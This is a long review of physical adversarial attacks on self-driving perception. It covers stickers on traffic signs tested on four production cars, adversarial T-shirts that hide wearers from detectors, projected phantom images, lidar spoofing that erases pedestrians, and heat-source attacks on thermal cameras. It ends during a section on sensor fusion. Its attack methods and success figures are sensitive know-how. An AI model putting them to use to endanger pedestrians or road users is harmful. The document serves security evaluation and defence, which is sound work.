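### Thirty combinations on four production cars

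News outlets reported in 2017 that stickers could confuse self-driving cars, but hardly anyone tested them on cars sold to the public. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found only two earlier studies that had tested such patches or posters on a commercial vehicle, each on a single model. Their study, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, covered four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They did not disclose which car gave which result.

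Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks using three published methods: the sticker researchers' attack on detectors, the method from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and a 2022 method whose designers had reported success on one commercial vehicle. Because the cars' models were black boxes, they built each pattern on two public detectors and relied on the patterns transferring to the cars. Two of the cars could recognize stop signs and three could recognize 25 mph limit signs, which are common near schools and homes. One car could recognize both and was counted in each group, so there were five functions to attack. Three methods, two public detectors and five functions made 30 combinations.

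The researchers tried each combination three times on the roof of an empty car park, on sunny afternoons. They drove towards the sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. The cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

| Car | Sign | Combinations in which the attack worked | Keeps a sign stored after it disappears |
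|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The attack succeeded all three times in two combinations, both against the same car's stop-sign function, and failed all three times in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between models. The published rates were also a poor guide to which method would work best. The sticker method had the lowest rate, 18.9%, but accounted for one of the two successes, while the method with the highest, 89.8%, failed on every car.

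Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three methods because none had public code. Their version of the stickers hid the sign from the original detector in 60.5% of frames, close to the published 63.5%, so poor copying probably does not explain the failures. Stored maps could not have helped the cars, since no map would contain a temporary sign on a roof.

Three runs are too few to judge any single combination, because an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing all three. But all 84 runs across the 28 combinations failed, which makes it hard to believe that these attacks work on production cars in general. This result is only loosely comparable with the 51.6% figure, because the original papers counted frames on research models, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches in cars.

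Their estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023 is also generous. It counts all the sales of five brands, although for four of them they tested only one model. They recorded what the dashboard displayed, which does not show whether any of the cars would have braked.

### Spatial memorisation

To find out why the attacks failed so often, Wang and colleagues showed an ordinary sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and drove past the empty spot. In three of the four cars, the software stored the sign's type and location every time until the car had passed that spot. Ordinary object tracking usually drops an object that has been out of sight for three seconds. Wang and colleagues call the longer-lasting design spatial memorisation, because the software discards the sign based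 on the car's position rather than the time elapsed.

With this design, one successful detection at any point in the approach defeats a hiding attack. An appearing attack has the opposite advantage, because one false detection is enough to store a sign that isn't there. If $h_i$ is the chance of hiding the sign at moment $i$, $a_i$ is the chance of making one appear, and the $n$ moments are independent, then

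$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} h_i \qquad\qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - a_i)$$

If a car has 20 moments at which it could store a sign, a pattern with a 90% chance of hiding a stop sign at each moment has only a 12% chance of hiding it throughout the approach ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$). A pattern with a 10% chance of creating a false sign at each moment has an 88% chance of creating at least one ($1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$). Someone comparing only the per-moment rates would therefore misjudge which attack is more dangerous.

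The number of chances a car has to store a sign depends on its speed and on how long storing takes. At 30 mph a car covers 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds, which gives it about two chances if storing a sign takes a full second and about 45 if it takes a twentieth of a second. The tests at 5 mph may therefore have favoured the cars, which took about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. At 30 mph they would have taken less than four, so an attack that failed on the roof might sometimes succeed in traffic.

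Real frames are not independent, however, because neighbouring ones look alike, so the true rate could be higher or lower. A pattern that works at the same 18 of the 20 moments on every approach averages 90% but never hides the sign for a whole approach. If success depends on the weather, and the pattern works at all 20 moments on nine days out of ten and at none on the tenth, it hides the sign for the whole of 90% of approaches. With the same 10% average, the false sign could appear at least once on anywhere from 10% to 100% of approaches.

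With full access to the models, Wang and colleagues found that their stickers hid a stop sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The average was 56.8%. When they combined these rates by distance with a range of speeds and storage times, the estimated success over a whole approach was 6.6%. The success rate of the method from *Seeing isn't Believing* fell from 87.1% to 45.1% in the same calculation, so memorisation does not defeat every hiding attack where the attacker knows the model.

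It is less certain that memorisation explains the results on the four cars. The car without it resisted all six combinations, and the only car the attacks fooled had it. Four cars are too few to read much into this pattern, but something else must have protected the car without memorisation. The simplest explanation is that patterns built on public detectors transferred poorly to the manufacturers' models. Wang and colleagues call memorisation only a potential major factor.

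### Follow-up tests in 2025 and 2026

If memorisation makes false signs easier to plant, appearing attacks should do better on production cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) reported that they did. The team, which includes two researchers from the four-car study, used an image generator to make pictures that look like graffiti or logos but that a detector classifies as road signs.

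The researchers drove two production cars past the pictures ten times for each scenario, clearing the cars' stored signs between runs. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false children-crossing sign in 97% of runs. In a survey of 121 people on how well the pictures were disguised, 21% thought the pictures for this attack showed a real sign, and only 41% thought such pictures were likely to appear in daily life.

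This fits the prediction, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the attack method was new and Ma and colleagues did not run a hiding attack on the same cars. An experimenter again watched the display, so the 97% does not mean that the cars slowed down. The evidence on braking comes from a simulator, in which a false stop sign made the vehicle stop in all ten runs. At night the false stop sign worked in only 47.8% of frames. Ma and colleagues argue that memorisation would raise this to 100% for the whole system, but they inferred that figure and did not test it on a production car at night.

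Other recent work has continued to test classifiers. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested patches along the edges of signs by printing small copies and photographing them. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (August 2026) tested the 2017 sticker method on a real 35 mph sign, using four classifiers at four distances of up to 4.6 metres. Ordinary versions of the classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and versions with a new defence did so in 12. The researchers had not designed the stickers to fool the defended versions, so the test probably overstates how well the defence works.

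### What carries over to pedestrians

A car can safely store the position of a stop sign because the sign will still be there when the car reaches it, but a pedestrian may have moved. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about four metres in three seconds, roughly the width of a traffic lane. A car that kept her first position until it had driven past would brake for empty road and might ignore where she now stood. Software can predict her movement for a short time, but she may stop or turn back.

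The long memory that protects a stop sign therefore doesn't protect a pedestrian from a hiding attack. The attack may not have to last long, either. A car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 7 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop. If a woman stepped out 40 metres ahead of it, a pattern that hid her for the first 26 metres, or just under two seconds, would make a collision hard to avoid. A tracker that waits for confirmation might also ignore an occasional detection during that time.

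The same wait makes a phantom pedestrian harder to create than a phantom sign, so the gap between hiding and appearing attacks should be narrower for pedestrians than in the sign example, where the figures were 12% and 88%. How much narrower depends on the tracker and the planner, and only closed-loop tests, in which the software's output moves the vehicle, can measure that.

Attacks on pedestrian detectors may well transfer poorly to production cars too, but the four-car study cannot establish this. In one car, two attacks worked every time on stop signs and never on speed limit signs, so a car's resistance to one kind of altered object is weak evidence that it will resist another.

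## Printed clothing that hides the wearer from a detector

Since 2019, researchers have printed adversarial patterns on cardboard, T-shirts and whole outfits that make an object detector miss the person wearing them. The early patterns have little effect on many newer detectors, and only a few studies have tested how a car responds to such clothing. Wearing a pattern would also be an odd way to attack somebody, because it endangers the wearer.

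### Lowering every score at once

To fool a classifier, an attacker only has to push one wrong label above the right one. To hide a person from a detector, the attacker has to defeat every candidate box, because any one of them can give her away. If $s_i$ is the confidence score of candidate box $i$ and $\tau$ is the threshold, she disappears only if

$$\max_i \, s_i < \tau$$

Removing duplicate boxes makes hiding the wearer harder. Suppose three boxes overlap a woman, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the software discards any box that scores below 0.5. Normally it keeps the 0.9 box and deletes the other two as duplicates. If an attack lowers only the highest score, to 0.3, the software discards that box but no longer deletes the 0.8 box as its duplicate, so it still reports a person. But the boxes cover mostly the same pixels, so a pattern that lowers one score tends to lower the others.

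The attacker therefore looks for a pattern $p$ that keeps even the highest score low on average:

$$\min_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\Big[\max_i \, s_i\big(x \oplus t(p)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a picture of a person, $t$ is a random combination of size, angle and lighting, and $\oplus$ means placing the pattern on the person. The averaging is the same as for the toy turtle. Some designs lower the boxes' average score instead of their highest score.

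Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, applied this idea to people. They designed a printed patch 40 cm square to defeat the detector YOLOv2, according to Computerworld. They tried minimising several quantities and found that lowering the objectness score worked best, according to their conclusions as quoted in Boing Boing's *A 40cm-square patch that renders you invisible to person-detecting AIs* (2019). They reported that the printed patches hid people "quite well" and suggested a T-shirt as the next step.

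Less than a week later, a website was selling T-shirts printed with the patch (Peng, 2019). David Ha, a Google researcher, said the pattern would be useless against any system that didn't use a variant of YOLOv2.

### From cardboard to cloth

Unlike cardboard, a shirt stretches and folds as its wearer walks. *Evading Real-Time Person Detectors by Adversarial T-shirt*, an early version of the next study, reports that the Leuven patch stopped working when a moving person wore it on a T-shirt.

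Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-Shirt! Evading Person Detectors in a Physical World*, accounted for folds in the fabric by adding them to the simulated viewing conditions. They used a thin plate spline, a mathematical model of how a thin sheet bends. It takes a set of points on the flat pattern and their positions on a worn shirt, then computes a smooth distortion that moves each point to its new position.

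The attack succeeded against YOLOv2 in 74% of cases when the researchers added the pattern digitally and in 57% when people wore printed shirts. The best earlier method succeeded in 18%. The 2019 preprint of *Adversarial T-shirt!* reports an outdoor success rate of 47%, compared with 36% for a version without the folding model and 17% for the Leuven patch. Modelling the folds added 11 percentage points, and the team's other changes apparently added more. The shirt also worked in 59% of cases against YOLOv2 and 48% against Faster R-CNN on people and in places that the researchers had not used to design it.

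A print on the chest goes out of view when the wearer turns. Hu, Huang and colleagues designed a texture that can cover a whole garment, so that some of it faces the camera from any side, and made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from it (*Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, 2022). Lin, Niu and colleagues found that printed clothes also significantly worsened detection by models that use event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures (*Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors*, 2025).

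### Transfer to newer detectors

Ha's objection has held up fairly well for the early patterns. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, designed clothing to defeat roadside surveillance cameras and compared it with older patterns, using the files that the original designers had released. All the patterns in this comparison came from YOLOv2. That detector missed 53% of simulated people with the Leuven patch and 50% with the T-shirt pattern, but only 13% to 17% with plain or random patches. Newer members of the same family found nearly everyone wearing the older patterns:

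| Pattern | Found by YOLOv8n (2023) | Found by YOLOv10n (2024) | Found by YOLOv12n (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven patch, 2019 | 92% | 97% | 95% |
| T-shirt, 2020 | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Whole-garment texture, 2022 | 97% | 95% | 97% |
| AdvSerial, 2026 | 64% | 67% | 92% |

The 2026 pattern hid about a third of the wearers from two of these detectors but was barely better than the 2019 patch against the newest one. The tests used the smallest version of each detector, and Huang and colleagues note that larger models generally resist such patterns better.

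How well a pattern worked against a detector it wasn't built on depended heavily on the two detectors involved. A pattern built on YOLOv5 hid people from YOLOv2 in 87% of cases, but patterns built on YOLO models hid them from Faster R-CNN in only 4% to 30%. Another table in the same paper lists a 79% success rate for a YOLOv2 pattern against Faster R-CNN, which is hard to reconcile with that range.

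Similarity between two detectors doesn't guarantee that a pattern will transfer well from one to the other either. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed clothing to hide people from drones. A pattern built on Faster R-CNN hid people from YOLOv9 in 56% of cases, compared with 14% for one built on YOLOv8, which is much more closely related to YOLOv9.

Some of the same researchers tried to improve transfer in two other 2026 papers. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked the detector's scores, box positions and removal of duplicates together, so that one stage could not make up for errors in another. They measured average precision, which combines how many people a detector finds with how many false boxes it adds, and set the result without a patch at 100%. With their patches, it stayed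 below 45% for every pair among eight detectors.

However, that table is hard to use because its labels and the accompanying text are inconsistent about which detector was attacked. For YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, precision was 1% in one direction and 44% in the other, but it is unclear which figure belongs to which direction. The team tested its printed patches only at distances of 0.5 to 1.5 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers 1.5 metres in about a tenth of a second, so these tests provide little evidence about driving.

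Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, used two detectors together to make one patch and tested it on only one other, SSD. SSD's average precision across all object classes was 57% with a plain grey patch and 32% with theirs. They did not measure how a car would respond, and in their driving simulator they put the patches on trucks.

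The most relevant test for driving may be Huang and colleagues' test of Sparse4D-v3, a detector that combines several cameras over time, on a small set of driving scenes. The detector's failure rate was 36% without any pattern, 66% with the 2026 pattern and 65% with the 2020 T-shirt pattern. The T-shirt pattern was almost as effective as the new one, even though it had hardly affected the newer YOLO models. Huang and colleagues present the test as one that older patterns fail, which was true of most of them but not of this one. A pattern's age therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will work on a particular system.

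The clothing also affected trackers. With DeepSORT, which relies on the detector's boxes, the longest gap in tracking rose from 10 frames to 74. At 25 frames a second, that is about three seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 41 metres. With SiamRPN++, which follows a person's appearance directly, the longest gap rose only from 6 frames to 8, but this kind of tracker needs something else to locate the person first.

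Walking weakened the effect. YOLOv5, the detector the researchers used to create the pattern, detected a standing person in 9% of frames and a walking person in 36%. The cameras were three to five metres above the ground, much higher than a car's, so neither figure applies directly to a pedestrian in front of a vehicle.

### Why earlier stop-sign attacks did not work on a whole vehicle

A detector can miss a pedestrian in most frames and still detect them in time for the car to stop. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested this in simulation, first with stop signs and then with pedestrians.

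Researchers printed full-size signs from three published attacks and filmed them along a real road, from 45 metres away down to 4. They used the videos to measure how often each of four detectors found the sign at each distance. They then drove a simulated vehicle towards a sign and randomly deleted detections to match the measured miss rates. If an attack had hidden the sign in 60% of frames at some distance, the software lost 60% of its detections there. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a controller, which moved the vehicle.

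At 25, 30 and 35 mph, the earlier attacks caused no stop-sign violations, although their average success at the component level was as high as 71.2%. The tracker always registered the sign while the vehicle still had room to stop, which took about 15 metres at 30 mph. One attack on YOLOv3 reduced detection beyond 20 metres, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the altered sign in 90% of frames.

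The 71.2% also overstates the attack's effect, because it includes signs that YOLOv2 would have missed anyway. It is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five farthest bands YOLOv2 found practically no signs, altered or not. Between 10 and 15 metres, it found the altered sign in 76% of frames and the ordinary one in 71%.

Wang and colleagues traced the failures to two faults in how researchers had designed the attacks. One was the mix of sizes in the simulated views. An object of height $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s = fL/D$ pixels tall, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. At a steady speed the number of frames is proportional to the distance covered, so the share of frames showing the object at size $s$ is proportional to

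$$\left|\frac{dD}{ds}\right| = \frac{fL}{s^2}$$

A pedestrian's height in the image doubles as a car approaches from 40 metres to 20, and doubles again from 20 metres to 10. At a steady speed, the second stretch takes half as long as the first. Earlier clothing designs gave every size equal weight, which overemphasised close views.

The other fault was ignoring how the vehicle brakes. Once the vehicle is too close to stop in time, hiding the object makes little difference. Wang and colleagues therefore concentrated the search on the stretch between where a detector first finds the object and the last point where the vehicle can still stop.

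With both changes, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average, and it varied greatly with speed. Against YOLOv5, the redesigned attack succeeded in all ten runs at 35 mph but in only one of ten at 25 mph, and that success required a further adjustment. The results also depended on the simulated vehicle's tracker and braking. When the researchers varied these at 35 mph, the older attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 18% of runs on average, all with gentle braking. The finding of no violations therefore holds only for a particular set-up. The tracker also lacked the longer memory for signs that researchers later found in production cars.

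### Simulated collisions with a pedestrian

The researchers then applied the same method to the adversarial T-shirt. The table gives the share of ten runs in which the simulated vehicle hit the pedestrian, first with the original design and then with the redesign.

| Speed | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20%, then 50% | 0%, then 50% | 0%, then 70% |
| 30 mph | 100%, then 100% | 50%, then 100% | 10%, then 80% |
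| 35 mph | 100%, then 100% | 80%, then 100% | 60%, then 90% |

The original averages about 47% and the redesign about 82%. Unlike the stop-sign attacks, the T-shirt caused failures of the whole vehicle even without the redesign.

With the redesigned shirt, the three detectors missed the wearer in 75% to 89% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, but found the wearer in at least 99% between 5 and 10 metres. Detection within 10 metres is too late for a car travelling at 35 mph to stop. If it brakes at 6 m/s² over the last 10 metres, it is still moving at about 25 mph when it reaches the wearer.

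The collision rates warrant considerable caution, mainly because the published results include no runs with an ordinary shirt. YOLOv2 did not detect an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 metres, so at higher speeds it might also detect an ordinary pedestrian too late to avoid a collision. If so, some of the 100% rates would be due to the weak detector rather than the shirt.

The stop-sign results give a rough idea of how much this could matter. For those, Wang and colleagues included only combinations of detector and speed in which the vehicle never ran past an unaltered sign, and they left three of the nine blank. (An earlier table in the paper lists no cases of the vehicle running past an unaltered sign at any speed, so the reason for the blanks isn't entirely clear.) Without the same three combinations, the average collision rates for pedestrians would be 23% with the original shirt and 73%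 with the redesign. The redesign would still make a large difference, but the original shirt would look much less dangerous. The right combinations to exclude may differ for pedestrians.

In this part of the study, the researchers placed the patterns digitally on video of real people rather than filming people wearing the shirts. They also deleted detections at random, but real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, which could make a tracker lose the pedestrian more or less often than it did here. Each cell of the table is based on ten runs, and five collisions in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%.

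The attacker also had full access to the detectors, and the software received no separate warning from lidar or radar. The simulation therefore shows that a shirt can defeat a simple but complete driving system, but it does not establish that one would defeat a robotaxi. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on real vehicles remains unclear, and they suggest checking camera detections of pedestrians against lidar. Defences that look for the patch itself might reduce the danger further.

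### Two pedestrians and a false stop sign

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, also put patterns on pedestrians' shirts, but they wanted the car to detect a stop sign. This appearing attack succeeds if the car stops. They used the CARLA driving simulator and Simlingo, a driving model that interprets the camera image with a language model. Of the 27 driving programs they considered, only Simlingo reliably stopped at stop signs and drove on when there were none.

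The researchers disguised the pattern as a flower that resembles a stop sign in colour and general shape. One shirt was too small to affect the car, so they also split the picture between two pedestrians. They removed the stop sign from a junction, placed the pedestrians on the pavement and counted the runs in which the car came to a full stop.

| Shirts | Standing still | Walking along with the car |
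|---|---|---|
| One person, adversarial pattern | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Two people, adversarial pattern | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Two people, plain flower picture | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Two people, ordinary shirts | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Movement mattered because the walkers stayed in the camera's view longer, and the repeated detections kept slowing the car. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that an attack has to last through the part of the approach that determines what the vehicle does.

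It is much less certain that the adversarial pattern mattered. If it added nothing to the plain flower, a lead of five to three or more would still occur by chance about one time in three. Even the lead over ordinary shirts could arise by chance about one time in fourteen. The driving model also detected more stop signs per detected pedestrian with the plain flower than with the adversarial version. On YOLOv5, the model the team used to build the pattern, the adversarial version produced false stop signs in 33% of images and the plain flower in under 1%. Apparently the pattern's advantage did not transfer to the driving model, and much of the effect there came from the flower's resemblance to a stop sign.

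Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also describe a 2023 attack by Tong Wang and others on an end-to-end driving model, in which a pattern on a pedestrian's clothes made the simulated car speed up and hit the pedestrian. They criticise the set-up as unrealistic because the pedestrian stood motionless in the middle of the road, facing the car. Even so, the attack suggests that a design without a separate pedestrian detector would not remove the problem.

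### Who would wear the pattern

Thys and colleagues had surveillance cameras in mind, which the wearer benefits from evading, but the same shirt puts its wearer at risk in front of a car. People who bought the shirts in 2019 presumably wanted privacy or a joke, and might never have thought about traffic. If a car did fail to detect one of them, nobody would have intended a crash, as with the failures involving reflective clothing.

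People have a better reason to wear a pattern to stop a car than to hide from it, because a pattern that the car mistakes for a stop sign is less dangerous to the wearer than one that hides them. But a pedestrian can usually stop a robotaxi by stepping in front of it, so the pattern would mainly let them do so from the pavement without being noticed.

To hurt someone else with a hiding attack, an attacker would have to get the victim to wear the pattern unknowingly, for instance as a gift or as part of a uniform. In principle, this could target a chosen person or group, but the attacker would have very little control over when or whether a car hit them. The victim would have to wear the garment uncovered while crossing in front of a vehicle whose model the pattern happens to fool, at a speed where late detection matters. Other sensors would also have to miss the victim, and any driver would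 have to fail to intervene. It is therefore hard to see why anyone would prefer this method to a more direct one.

This would change if a pattern could hide people who weren't wearing it. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a patch by Liu and colleagues that can sit anywhere in an image and make a detector miss every object in it. The patch cut YOLO's average precision from 65.7% to 0.02%. That effect was measured on the detector alone, and a roadside patch would fill only a small and changing part of a moving car's view. A patch that worked from the roadside would let an attacker endanger pedestrians without getting them to wear anything, but the attacker still couldn't target a particular pedestrian.

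## Attacks on cameras, lidar and thermal sensors

Besides using printed patterns to change the scene that a vehicle's sensors record, an attacker can interfere with the measurement, for example by sending laser light into a lidar or placing a heat source in front of a thermal camera. On a private road, researchers hid a pedestrian from a lidar on a car travelling at 60 km/h. When they attacked a vehicle that was driving itself, it hit an inflatable car at 5 km/h. Sensor fusion is the usual response to such results, but how much it helps depends on how the software combines the sensors and whether one cause can disable several of them.

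### Projected images of pedestrians

A camera records the brightness and colour of light from each direction but doesn't measure distance, so the software has to infer from shape, size and surroundings whether a person is standing in the road. This method fails when something looks like a person but isn't solid, such as a projected picture.

*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) showed that two commercial driver-assistance systems treated flat images as real objects, even when the images appeared for only a fraction of a second. False road signs in an advertisement on a digital billboard made one car stop suddenly. The projections included pedestrians, according to *Ghost Attack* (2026), a paper on face recognition that attributes the problem to the loss of depth. The first version of *Phantom of the ADAS* also describes cars braking and steering into the lane of oncoming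 traffic.

In *‘Phantom’ menace endangers AV passengers, says study*, Spencer (2020) reported Nassi as saying that the cause was neither a bug nor poor code. The systems recognised the shapes correctly but had no way to reject an image without depth. Because the researchers observed what cars did, their results are better evidence of how cars behave on the road than a detector's scores would be, although the systems they tested are now at least six years old.

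A phantom pedestrian mostly endangers the car's occupants and people in the traffic behind, because the car may brake hard. The car could also hit a real pedestrian if it swerved to avoid the phantom, but the attacker would have little control over that.

### Removing an obstacle from lidar data

If the echo of a lidar's laser pulse returns after time $t$, the distance to the object is

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

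where $c$ is the speed of light and the division by two accounts for the journey out and back. The measurement assumes that an incoming pulse is an echo of the lidar's own light. Two further rules help in normal driving. Where several echoes arrive from one direction, the lidar usually keeps the strongest. The software also discards points that seem to lie right beside the sensor, since these often come from rain or the car's own roof.

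In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) made obstacles vanish from lidar data. A roadside laser sent false echoes that appeared to come from very close to the lidar. The lidar recorded these instead of the weaker echoes from a pedestrian, and the software then discarded them as too close, leaving no points where the pedestrian stood. Unlike a printed pattern, this attack doesn't depend on which detection model the car uses, because it removes the data before it reaches the model.

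The researchers put a spinning 16-beam lidar on top of a stationary vehicle and had a pedestrian walk past four metres in front of it. The laser device stood eight metres from the lidar. While the pedestrian was in the affected area, every lidar point on their body disappeared.

In a test with a moving car, the team used a traffic cone as the target for safety, and the car approached it from five metres away at about 5 km/h. The attack removed the whole cone 83.6% of the time and at least 90% of its points 92.7% of the time. It was weaker at longer distances and in daylight.

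No driving software controlled the vehicle in these tests. Collisions with a pedestrian happened only in a simulator, where Baidu's Apollo software drove at up to 32 km/h towards a person on a crossing. The simulated car could hit an obstacle even when the obstacle was in the affected area for only 40% of the journey, because the car sped up while the road seemed clear and then had too little room to stop. However, the simulation assumed that every point in the affected area disappeared, which did not always happen on the test site.

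### Lidar attacks at driving speed

A car moving at 5 km/h is much easier to attack than one in traffic. In 2025, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, presented the first tests at higher speeds. The researchers also used newer lidars, some of which vary the timing of their pulses or mark the pulses so that the sensor can recognise its own. Varying the timing prevents an attacker from placing a precise false object, because that requires predicting the scan, but the researchers could still remove real objects from the scan. An earlier study of nine commercial lidars by the same lead researcher found weaknesses in both older and newer designs, according to Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*.

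The team mounted a lidar on a car and drove it along a private road at up to 60 km/h, starting the attack from about 110 metres away. For safety, the pedestrian stood two metres to the side of the lane. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian with two of the lidars, both without the attack and under attack at 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Lidar A, attack | Lidar A, no attack | Lidar B, attack | Lidar B, no attack |
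|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50 to 60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40 to 50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30 to 40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20 to 30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10 to 20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0 to 10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

With lidar A, the attack hid the pedestrian almost continuously until the car was 20 metres away. That is the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time, so a car relying on this lidar would probably detect someone in its path too late to stop.

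The result for lidar B, which marks its pulses, is harder to interpret. Between 20 and 30 metres, its detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without an attack. The attack clearly worked at longer distances, but a car that first detects a person 30 metres ahead still has 10 metres to spare, or about 0.6 seconds at that speed. Much of the remaining danger would come from the detector's poor performance even without an attack.

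The researchers then attacked a development vehicle driving itself with Autoware, an open-source driving system, and using lidar to find obstacles. Normally it stopped seven metres before an inflatable car the size of an SUV. Under attack, it drove into the inflatable car at 5 km/h. At that speed, a vehicle can stop in well under a metre, so even a late detection could have prevented the crash. The test is good evidence that a lidar attack can defeat a simple but complete driving system, though it did not involve a pedestrian or normal traffic speed.

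This kind of attack comes closer to targeting a particular person than a sticker or a shirt does, because the attacker can see who is crossing and choose when to begin. But the attacker needs specialised equipment and has to keep it aimed at a small sensor on a moving car. The car may also still brake if another sensor detects the pedestrian.

### Thermal cameras

Some companies add thermal cameras to their vehicles to detect people at night or in fog. These cameras measure the infrared radiation that objects give off. Their software rescales the contrast of each picture to fit a wide range of temperatures into a limited number of shades. As a result, a very hot object in view can leave a pedestrian in almost the same shade as the background.

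Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues presented this attack in *The Heat is On* in February 2026. They used three thermal cameras and ran the images through three detectors. In one test, a car started 50 metres away and drove at 40 km/h towards a person standing beside a heat source. The detectors missed the person in 93% to 100% of images from two of the cameras, and in 43% to 78% of images from the third.

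The researchers do not report miss rates for the same drive without the heat source. In an earlier night test with a stationary camera and no heat source, the detectors found a pedestrian 5 to 12 metres away at least 96% of the time, so poor detection is unlikely to explain all the misses during the drive. For that test, however, the researchers had adjusted one camera to imitate a scene with a wide range of temperatures, which makes the attack easier. Such scenes may be common, since 19% to 70% of the images in three public collections met this condition, depending on the collection and the camera's setting.

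The same team also created false pedestrians. A thermal camera regularly corrects for drift, and a hot object in view during the correction can leave an imprint that remains after the object has gone. The team used a person-shaped heat source to produce an imprint that lasted while the car drove 500 metres at 40 km/h. The detectors marked it as a pedestrian in at least 91.8%, 83.6% and 55.1% of images from the three cameras. The heat source had to be within about three metres of the camera beforehand, which might happen at a traffic light but is unlikely in moving traffic.

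These are component-level results, because no driving system was controlling the car. A tracker might reject the imprint because it stays in the same part of the picture, whereas a real person appears larger as the car approaches. Bhupathiraju and colleagues revised the rescaling, which reduced the loss in detection performance from 50% to 4% in their tests.

### Stereo cameras, laser light and tape

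A stereo system gets depth from two cameras placed side by side. The software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far its position has shifted. If $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ the distance between the cameras and $s$ the shift, the depth is

$$z = \frac{fB}{s}$$

Suppose $f$ is 1,000 pixels and $B$ is 0.3 metres. An object 20 metres away then shifts by 15 pixels between the two pictures. If the object has a repeated pattern, the software may match a stripe in one picture with a neighbouring stripe in the other. A mistaken shift of 20 pixels would put the object at 15 metres, and a shift of 10 pixels would put it at 30 metres.

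Researchers have exploited this ambiguity by projecting a pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a press release about a study due for presentation in November 2026. Part of the pattern seemed close enough to trigger a response such as automatic braking. The team used simulations and a real vehicle, and found the same weakness in several sensors, algorithms and trained models.

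The release gives no distances or speeds and mentions no test with a pedestrian. An error that makes an obstacle seem farther away, rather than closer, would be more dangerous to someone crossing. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, pointed out that ordinary repeated patterns can also cause the error, so manufacturers have a reason to fix it even if they consider an attack unlikely.

An attacker can also shine a laser at an ordinary camera to create misleading patterns in the image. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier versions of this attack needed constant adjustment and were difficult to use in real time. The paper proposes a defence fast enough to run while the car is driving.

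Tape is a simpler tool. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes an attack, presented by researchers from Munich in August 2026, in which someone sticks a particular tape over a lidar or a camera. The attacker has to touch the vehicle, but the sensors are on the outside and owners rarely inspect them. Unlike a laser beam, tape stays in place after the attacker leaves, so it could endanger anyone the car encounters later but would be a poor way to target a particular person.

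### When one cause affects two sensors

The argument for fusion is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss a person 1% of the time, and the car brakes if either sensor detects someone. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 = 0.01\%$$

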